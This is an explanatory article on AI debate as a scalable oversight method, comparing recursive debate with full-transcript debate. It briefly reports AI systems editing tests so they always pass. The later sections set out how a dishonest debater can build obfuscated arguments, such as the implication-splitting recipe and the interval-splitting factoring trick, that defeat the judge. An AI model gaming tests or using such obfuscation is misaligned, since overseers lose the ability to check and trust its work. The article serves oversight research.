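# Recursive debate versus complete written arguments in AI oversight

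## Two ways to let a person judge an argument too long to read

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems, the debaters, defend opposite answers to a question before a judge, either a human or a model standing in for one, who decides which debater won. Each debater is rewarded for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* and based it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, has an advantage over the dishonest one, who defends a wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts then rewards honesty even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

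The two main formats are recursive debate and full-transcript debate. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one, and repeat this with that one alone until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. In a full-transcript debate, one side writes out the whole argument, then the other side points to one step it says is wrong. Either way, the judge has one small thing to check. The formats differ in how much the debaters have to write and in what the honest debater has to know to win.

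### Why human judgement runs short

Developers train AI systems largely by reward, which means scoring a system's attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can easily score some tasks, for example by checking a numerical answer in mathematics or running automatic tests on code. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that such checks miss more as tasks get broader. Their example is an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. Nobody writes down every requirement of such a project, for instance that the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then report the most surprising one. Someone has to judge whether the work is sound, and even an expert would find that hard from the finished paper and code.

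Weak automatic checks also cause harm. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, and that in some systems the habit has spread to dishonest behaviour on tasks unrelated to code.

A person has to judge the argument, and people read slowly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts laws or contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Because every passage matters, an expert has to read a whole contract to produce one training example.

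Software companies already face a version of this shortage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it joins the product. The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, so much of the remaining human review was thin. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against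 a sudden collapse in quality, though that measure misses many kinds of defect.

This was one unusually keen company, but Fortune (2026) reported a similar account from Boris Cherny of Anthropic, where code review became the constraint once AI had taken over writing the code. People disagree about what to do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants a person involved at every step. StrongDM even instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

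Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback on work that its supervisors cannot check in full. Debate is meant to make better use of the supervisors' limited time by having a second AI system find the part of the work most worth checking.

### The argument as a tree

A person can check some claims correctly without further help. For example, anyone with access can look up whether "The production server runs version 2.3 of this library" is true. A claim like this is called a human-judgeable step. "This code change is correct" is harder to check, but it rests on smaller claims about parts of the code, which rest on still smaller claims, ideally until every claim at the bottom is human-judgeable. Together, these claims form an argument tree, with the original claim at the root and the human-judgeable steps as the leaves. A complete argument, also called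 a full transcript, is the entire tree written out.

If every claim in such a tree splits into ten subclaims and the splitting goes six levels deep, the tree has a million leaves, but a single line of dispute from the root to a leaf passes through only six splits. Irving and colleagues proposed showing the judge only that line, reasoning that two strong opponents will have steered it to the point that matters. They compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation. One game between strong players is still evidence of which opening was better, and a novice can count the score at the end.

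### One code change, debated twice

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both formats with a large pull request that an AI system wrote. Suppose the pull request changes a company's billing software. The first debater, who wrote the change, defends it, and the second reviews it for flaws.

In the recursive format, the reviewer opens with a specific charge, for example that the function that totals invoices returns the wrong amount for one particular invoice. The rest of the change is then no longer in dispute. The author traces the function line by line on that invoice and maintains that the amount is right. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, a call to a rounding function in an outside library, and says the library doesn't round the way the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer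 answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed on the production server. The judge looks up the version and decides the debate without having understood the pull request or read most of it.

A version number can decide the verdict on a large change because the author's defence of the whole change depends on it. If the reviewer is right about the version, the author's defence of the library call fails, and so do the defences of the function and the change. If the author is right, the evidence is weaker, since a matching version number does not prove that the other functions work. It supports the author only because the reviewer was free to attack any part of the change and had every reason to choose the strongest attack available. A verdict for the author is therefore only about as reliable as the reviewer's ability to find flaws.

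Something close to the reviewer's half of this already happens in practice. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.) The change added more than a million lines, and Sumner asks how anyone can review that much code. Part of his answer was an existing test suite with a million assertions, which a new product would usually lack. The other part was reviewer models that saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them traced a memory error to a single library call. The call returned while the library was still using a piece of memory, and the surrounding code, which had compiled without errors, then freed that memory too early. This example shows a model narrowing an enormous change down to a point that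 a person could look up, although it was not a debate, since there was no opposing debater and no human verdict on each dispute.

In a full-transcript debate over the same billing change, the author has to document how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer raises any objection, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. For the invoice function, the author includes the trace. For the library call, the author gives the installed version, where to confirm it, and how that version rounds. The author documents every other function just as thoroughly, including the hundreds that no one would have questioned. The reviewer goes through all of this and points to one step, perhaps the line that gives the installed version. The judge checks only that line and any earlier lines it relies on.

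The whole argument is written out, but the judge does not read all of it. The work falls on the author, who must write it all, and on the reviewer, who must search it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call writing out the full argument "a significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate. It is still worth considering because recursion has a weakness. A dishonest debater can split a claim so that both sides know one part is false but neither can tell which. Such an obfuscated argument can leave the honest reviewer unable to point to the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to a pull request that crams all its logic into one giant function, surely full of bugs that even its author could not locate.

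### Three costs

Whether a debate format is efficient depends on which cost one has in mind.

The first is what the judge must check. The theory papers call the judge the verifier and represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. They measure the checking in judge queries, the number of times the judge consults the oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, the number of bits the judge reads. This measure doesn't limit the length of the debate, so the transcript could be any length even if the judge reads very little of it.

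The two methods differ in how much the debaters must write. In the tree with ten-way splits and six levels, debaters in a recursive debate write ten subclaims at each split the debate passes through, or sixty in all. For a complete argument, they must write about 1.1 million claims. The judge may still check a single leaf with either method.

Debaters can need an enormous amount of computation to produce a short statement. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a large number. For a number of 300 binary digits, the answer fits on two lines, but the best method they cite would need roughly 2 to the power of 150 steps, far beyond any computer. The same problem can arise in a recursive debate. The reviewer needs only one word to choose one of ten subclaims, but each subclaim has 100,000 leaves beneath it, and a reviewer with no quicker way to find the false one may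 have to check every leaf. Recursion therefore reliably reduces how much the debaters write, but whether it also reduces how much they must compute depends on what they already know.

Only the first of these takes human time, because the judge's queries go to an actual person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that the debaters also consult human judgement, but do so by predicting what a person would say, using knowledge from training. Irving and colleagues suggest reducing the human time by training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people decide only some of the debates. *Writeup* describes debates between human experts that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. They gave the judge at most ten minutes to read and decide, and wanted correct verdicts more than 90% of the time.

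Even if each debate takes little work to judge, the total is still large because training requires a great many debates. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says current models are not very good at debating or judging, and he expects debate to need about as much human feedback as developers already use for ordinary training from human ratings.

### Names for what a judge can check

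The theory borrows its vocabulary from computational complexity, which sorts questions by the resources it takes to answer or check them. A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual stand-in for "feasible". Exponential growth, where each extra symbol can double the work, soon becomes hopeless. Five classes of yes-or-no questions matter for debate:

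- **P** contains the questions that a judge can answer alone in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof was to find.
- **MA** is like NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking and may err with a small probability.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it has to run for exponentially long.
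- **NEXP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

Irving and colleagues compare complexity classes to ways of training an AI system. Training resembles P when people can demonstrate the right answer themselves, and NP when they can only recognise a good answer once they see it. A debate with polynomially many turns reaches PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Barnes and colleagues added a rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that has not seen the later turns, which in theory extends the reach to NEXP. Irving and colleagues say their comparisons are only analogies, and they do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.

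Full-transcript debate corresponds to versions of NP and MA in which verification can use human judgement. These classes cover the problems whose solutions people could verify by going through a long written argument step by step, if they had the time. Full-transcript debate reduces the number of steps they have to check, but someone must still be able to write the argument down. Recursive debate is appealing because it might also settle questions whose argument trees have exponentially many leaves, which no debater could write out.

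## Recursive debate and the conditions under which it works

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate reaches PSPACE in an idealised game where the debaters play perfectly and the judge is a computer program. How much of this result carries over to real debaters and human judges depends on the proof's assumptions.

### The game

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The rules don't require either debater to defend a wrong answer, although researchers often assign sides in experiments to test whether the honest debater wins. After training, developers can ask a model for its answer without running a debate.

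Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday destination. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It can't end when the judge is confident, because in this example the judge would have been confident after each statement and wrong at least once.

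Each debater looks for the one objection that the other can't answer, rather than listing everything relevant to the two places. If the first debater drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was already a good enough reason to reject Alaska. A debater also loses if the opponent refutes just one of its points, however good the others were. Competitive debating among people has almost the opposite rule, which penalises anyone who leaves an opponent's argument unanswered. AI debate needs the stricter rule because otherwise a single line of dispute couldn't represent the whole tree of arguments.

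A debate game is at equilibrium when neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible at every equilibrium.

### Why a fast judge can decide PSPACE

For the proof, they replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and answers "true" or "false". Without any debate, H looks at the question q alone, and the questions it can decide are those in P. If one debater may add a supporting statement x, the answer is "yes" when there is some x that makes H accept:

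∃x H(q, x)

This gives NP. Now let the second debater reply with a statement y, chosen to make H reject. The first debater wins only if it can find an x that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Every further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), and as far as anyone knows, each one lets the judge decide harder questions. A standard theorem of complexity theory shows that any problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. So for every such problem there is a fast judge H under which the first debater wins exactly when the answer is "yes", provided both debaters play perfectly.

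The debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE either. Barnes and colleagues point out that a computer could work out who wins by trying all possible debates one after another, using only enough memory to hold a single transcript. This might take exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

The theorem covers perfect play, which training can only approximate. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They knew of no theory showing that training would converge, though they took some hope from systems that learned Go and chess by playing themselves. Their own experiment was a toy game about images of handwritten digits.

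### Twenty rounds to find one wrong step

PSPACE includes the problem of running a program for exponentially many steps, if the program's state (everything in its memory at one moment) stays small. The debate for this problem is one of the simplest recursive debates.

Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 (2^20) steps. The debaters agree on its starting state, but the dishonest debater has claimed a false final state. In each round, the dishonest debater has to give the state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the honest debater compares it with the true one. If the claimed midpoint is false, the honest debater disputes the first half. If it is true, the debaters agree on the midpoint, so the error must lie in the second half. Either way, the remaining stretch is half as long, starts from a state that both accept, and ends in a false one.

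Here is how the debate goes if the dishonest debater's version first departs from the truth at step 700,001:

| Round | Disputed steps run from | Claimed midpoint | Half the honest debater disputes | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | after 524,288: true | second | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | after 786,432: false | first | 262,144 |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | after 655,360: true | second | 131,072 |
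| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | after 720,896: false | first | 65,536 |
| … | | | | |
| 20 | 700,000 to 700,002 | after 700,001: false | first | 1 |

The judge runs step 700,001 from the agreed state, gets a different result from the one claimed, and rules for the honest debater. The dishonest debater can't avoid losing by inventing new midpoints, because the honest debater can answer both a true midpoint and a false one. When the roles are reversed, an honest debater who names the true midpoint each time will end at a correct step, whichever halves the opponent picks.

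This depends on the honest debater knowing the true state at each of the 20 midpoints. It can learn these states by running the program once and keeping a record. Otherwise it would have to guess which half to dispute each time, and if the dishonest version contains only one false step, 20 random guesses would lead to that step in about one in a million debates.

### The same search between two servers

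Computer scientists had worked out this kind of search long before anyone applied it to AI oversight. They wanted a customer with a weak computer to be able to pay someone else to run a long program and check that the result is right. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier who listens to several strong provers, at least one of them honest, to Feige and colleagues, who also noticed that the provers can be treated as competitors. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) presented a version, tested on commercial cloud servers, in which the customer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. A later version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its usual name. Both papers describe a prototype, Quin, that handles ordinary Windows programs.

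Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain how a referee settles a dispute between two servers over the result of a program. Each server reports a hash of the final state, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes. If the fingerprints differ, the referee uses binary search to find a step before which the servers' fingerprints match and after which they don't. One server then supplies the few pieces of memory that this step reads or writes, with evidence that they belong to the agreed fingerprint, and the referee runs the step. Doubling the number of steps the program runs adds only one round to the search.

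A fingerprint can cover a large state because the servers build it as a tree. They hash each piece of memory, then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) also uses the tree to locate disagreements. Two servers that disagree about a node must disagree about at least one of the two nodes below it, so following the disagreement down leads to the first block of data on which they differ.

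Blockchains now use the method to keep long computations off the main chain, which acts as referee if two parties report different results. In *Dave* (2024), one such design, the referee needs to check only one state transition to eliminate a false claim.

These protocols work because each step of a program is unambiguous. Any server can run the whole program, so an honest one always has the correct intermediate states, and the referee judges the last step correctly unless someone finds two states with the same fingerprint. In an AI debate, an argument in ordinary language replaces the program and a person's judgement replaces the final check, so none of these guarantees holds automatically.

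### Rules for debates in ordinary language

Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics questions in free text. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added another question. Dishonest debaters could keep responding this way, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably.

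The researchers responded with a structured format that forces the debaters to narrow the dispute. A round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four short claims at the same time. Each argument, including the position it supports, may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's claims or to the way they fit together.
3. The other debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, or challenges it.
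4. The debate moves to one challenged objection, and the next round is about that alone.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In this version, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, so as not to make things too easy for the honest one. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had changed this and added several rules, each in response to a particular problem:

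| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| A debater avoids precise answers and steers away from its weak points | The debaters state separate claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| One debater controls how the judge thinks about the question | Both debaters make a case of their own, and both attack the other's |
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Every round includes the question of which answer the claims support, and the debaters can continue on that question |
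| A claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false | The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better |
| A debater changes what its words meant | The opponent can question a saved copy of that debater |
| A debater raises the same question again and again | Choosing where to continue costs part of the chooser's score |
| A debater wins by overstating its confidence | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

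The last two rules deal with problems of structured debate itself. If chance decides which debater chooses the next branch, the dishonest one can return to the same question whenever it is picked, and the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check. One of the rules prevents this by having both debaters state after each round whether they will give up a little of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it chooses the branch, and if both will, chance decides which of them chooses.

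The scoring rule matters because honest answers are often uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who picks the better answer will prefer the dishonest debater 98% of the time, whenever the claim turns out to be true. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by how much evidence the outcome gives for its probabilities over the opponent's. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when such a claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over a hundred such claims, it would on average gain about 2 points from the true ones and lose more than 10 on the false ones.

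### Questioning a saved copy

Ambiguity was harder to fix than evasion. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater argues that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The claim that displacement increases is true only on the first reading, but it would imply a spill only on the second. Whichever part the honest debater attacks, the opponent can say it meant the other reading, and explaining the trick to a judge takes more text than the format allows.

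Cross-examination is meant to prevent this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, and quote the answers to the judge. Because the copy was saved at that point, its answers can't depend on which part of the argument the opponent later attacked. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said this was one of the things that made the method look much more promising to her. Saving a copy is possible only because the debaters are models. In trials with people, the researchers had to let debaters go back and replay a round if an answer surprised the opponent.

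A small debate by Barnes and colleagues shows how the whole format works. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater says there are four. To defend five, the dishonest debater claims that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks the saved copy what "between" means, and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the range would have contained two primes, but the argument would have counted 5 twice, and the honest debater could have attacked how the claims were combined.

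In theory, cross-examination reaches NEXP because it can handle intermediate states that are too large for the judge to read. In the search by halves, the debaters have to write each midpoint in a form the judge can read. If the state is larger than the whole transcript, the dishonest debater can only describe the midpoint vaguely, and the description may fit a huge number of exact states. Some follow correctly from the start and others lead correctly to the claimed end, but none does both. The honest debater then can't choose a half, because the dishonest one will decide which state it meant after hearing the choice.

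A copy saved at the start of the debate removes that freedom. The honest debater could ask it about any bit of the state at any moment in the computation. The copy's more frequent answer for each bit determines one exact state for every moment, and together these states form a complete record of the computation that nobody has to write out. Since both debaters are copies of the same model, the proof lets the honest one predict these answers and search the record by halves as before. At the final step, only a few bits matter. If the dishonest debater sticks to the recorded bits, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater asks the saved copy about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction. The saved copy serves the same purpose as the fingerprint in refereed delegation, which also commits a party to details that the referee never reads.

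It is unclear what training on this game would converge to. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies give answers that agree with one another but that the opponent, which is the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one, and they think the game has no equilibrium.

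### What has to hold for the honest side to win

Better rules help only if three conditions hold. The disputed claim must break down into parts that a person can judge, the honest debater must be able to tell which part is false, and the judge must be right about the last part debated.

Plenty of knowledge doesn't break down this way. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinky springs. Videos clearly showed the correct answer, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation for it, so they had no argument to break into smaller parts. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a related difficulty with AI models, which may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout their training data. A judge would have to go through the data to check that it did.

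Splitting an argument may fail even when the argument is made of steps. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick an unusual result every time, so that no single step looks implausible but the final outcome would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They also point out that splitting works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in a count of primes, but that it is unclear whether it works when someone has to weigh different kinds of evidence.

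The judge's final decision has to be right because the whole verdict depends on it. In the theorem, the judge is right by definition, since H is the standard of correctness. For human judges, Irving and colleagues discuss a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. They suggest narrowing the dispute to a single inference, such as whether something is unique given that two other things are. A person might check that inference without understanding the terms, though Irving and colleagues admit that the idea will leave readers uneasy. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and seeing only a small part of it may add to the risk of error.

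Recursive debate also requires that the honest debater can find the false part. Refereed delegation meets this requirement because an honest server can run the program. The PSPACE theorem meets it by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano confirm that the NEXP result needs the same assumption. The assumption matters most for very long computations, where recursion could help the judge most. Debaters could search a program of 2 to the power of 300 steps by halves in only 300 rounds, and the judge would still check a single step, but no debater could run the program to learn its correct state at each midpoint.

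Barnes and Christiano expected real debaters to have limited computing power. They hoped that a capable model would have learned concepts it could use to find the flaw in an argument and guide the judge to it without working through every step. They later called this hope overly optimistic, because a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument.

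## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A few false steps are enough to make the argument fail.
- The argument is so large that a random search would probably miss those steps.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

Under these conditions, an honest debater can truthfully say of any single step only that it has a small chance of being false. The dishonest debater doesn't know where its own argument goes wrong either, but it can still win.

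A long argument isn't necessarily obfuscated, because a debater that has run a million-step program can still point directly to the false step. An obfuscated argument can also be precise. A saved copy of the debater that made it could answer every question about it clearly and consistently, and the honest debater still wouldn't know which step to attack.

Barnes and colleagues describe a small example from 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure. This seemed to imply that the pressures in the two pipes differed, and so the distances did too. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but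 couldn't say which step was at fault. The argument had only about five steps, so someone could eventually have worked through them all. An obfuscated argument poses the same problem but has far too many steps to check this way.

The problem remains central to work on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscation as the main way a debate's verdict could differ from that of the fully expanded argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the honest debater can do no better than guess at random, and describes the search for a remedy as active research.

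### A composite number with no factors

The clearest example uses a number that both debaters know is composite (divisible by some smaller number other than 1) but that neither can factor. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Some encryption relies on numbers like this because multiplying two primes is easy but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product.

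The Miller–Rabin test can nevertheless quickly show that such a number is composite. A simpler, related test uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, then 2 to the power of n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

Now suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater picks an interval to dispute, and the dishonest debater divides it into q smaller intervals. They repeat this until only one candidate is left, which the judge can test with a single division.

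The debaters only need to consider candidates up to the square root of the number, because the smaller of its two prime factors must be in that range. Exactly one interval then contains a factor, so exactly one of the q claims is false. For RSA-2048, this leaves more than 10^308 candidates, and with q = 10 the debate takes 309 rounds. An honest debater that knew the smaller prime would choose the right interval every time and win, but one that has to guess has less than a 1 in 10^308 chance of doing so. It also can't find a better way to choose, because making 309 correct choices would amount to factoring the number.

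The dishonest debater does almost no work, since it only has to divide intervals into equal parts. The original question was easy for both debaters and became intractable only because the dishonest debater chose how to split it.

Barnes and colleagues point out that the trick can arise whenever the honest debater can show that something exists but can't produce it, not only with prime numbers. The opponent divides up all the places where the thing might be and claims that each one is empty.

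They also give an example in which the error is a matter of degree. The debaters want to count the items with some property in a long list. They know the exact total and can count short stretches exactly, but they can only estimate the count for anything in between. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high, then gives counts for the two halves that add up to it, so each is about 4 too high on average. The honest debater has only rough estimates for the halves, so it can't show that either count is wrong and has to pick one at random to dispute. The expected error in the disputed stretch falls to 2 in the next round and 1 in the one after. If another dozen or more rounds remain before the stretch is short enough to count, the dishonest debater's final figure will probably be correct.

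### One false leaf in 1,024

In the factoring example, the debaters can't find the flaw because factoring is hard. Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic for defending any false claim, which works as long as the dishonest debater can keep finding statements that are about as likely to be true as false.

The recipe uses "if … then" claims. In formal logic, "if A then F", written A ⇒ F, is false only when A is true and F is false. Let F be the false claim the debater has to defend. It chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows, and argues:

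1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the error is in claim 2, and if A is false, the error is in claim 1. The debater defends each claim in turn with another uncertain statement, B for claim 1 and C for claim 2:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again each pair implies the claim above it, and again only one of the four is false:

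| If A is | and | the only false leaf is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
| false | B is false | 1.2 |
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |

Each row has a probability of one in four. The debater can split any claim X the same way, by picking an uncertain statement Y and replacing X with "Y ⇒ X" and "(Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X". If X is true, both parts are true. If X is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on whether Y is true. However often the debater repeats the split on a false X, exactly one leaf is false, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

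After ten splits, the tree has 1,024 leaves. The honest debater can prove that one of them is false, but it has to guess which way to go at each split, so its chance of reaching the false leaf is one in 1,024, or about 0.1%. A judge who checked one leaf at random would have the same chance, and would have to check 512 leaves for a 50% chance of finding the error. The dishonest debater states only 20 claims in ten rounds, two at each split along the disputed line, rather than writing the whole tree.

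The 2020 debate rules let a debater make one probability depend on another answer. The honest debater can therefore state exactly what it knows, which is that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, A ⇒ F is certainly false. The judge then knows that the two claims can't both hold, but not which one to examine.

A debater can follow the recipe more loosely in ordinary language. It looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make. The subclaim must be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It must also be substantial enough that assuming it would help support the answer if the subclaim were false. The debater then asserts the subclaim and argues that its answer follows. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something that happens to be true or has made enough false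 assumptions to easily derive a false conclusion.

### The physics debates

Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano then observed that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the resulting arguments looked much like honest ones.

Many of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that require little calculation. The debaters knew more physics than the judges and had thought about the problems at length. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters and invited outsiders to try to break the protocol.

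The judges were lay people, many hired through online platforms, and inattention was a problem from the start. The researchers eventually screened them with a short test, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who would still find the debate questions hard.

Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. The argument fails if they don't, or if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano knew of no easy way to find the error without checking every node. At the early splits, they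 couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. They believed they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of some honest arguments as trees. Two of these trees already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed at the leaves, where the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

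Such small disagreements can still decide the debate. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without raising an objection that looks extreme. In a third honest tree, about three icebergs, more than 20 nodes led to leaves in only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because its author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it.

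All this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give. Barnes told Filan in the interview that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this reliably. They had written a number of the arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that people could get good at it with practice. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically". Without that test, we can't rule out that an independent physicist could find the errors fairly quickly. But a failure by human debaters wouldn't settle the matter either, because, according to the same reply, the strategy may be possible for AI models even if people aren't naturally good at it.

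Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further, saying that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments and that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The pipes example supports the first point, since Barnes hadn't set out to construct an error there that nobody could find. The human debates don't show whether training would push AI debaters towards obfuscation too.

### What the judge sees

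Obfuscation would do little harm if a judge could recognise it. Barnes and Christiano argue that the judge often can't, because a long honest argument under attack from a dishonest opponent looks almost the same:

| | Honest long argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| Its author says | A flaw is too unlikely to matter | A flaw is too unlikely to matter |
| The opponent says | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |
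| A step checked at random is | Always correct | Almost always correct |

Only the last row helps the judge tell the two cases apart, and it helps only a little. Suppose the judge starts by thinking the cases equally likely and that an obfuscated argument would have one false leaf among 1,024. If the judge checks 100 leaves at random and finds them all correct, the chance that the argument is obfuscated falls only from 50% to about 47%. The judge has to check most of the tree to tell the cases apart reliably. Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power for that, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human look for errors.

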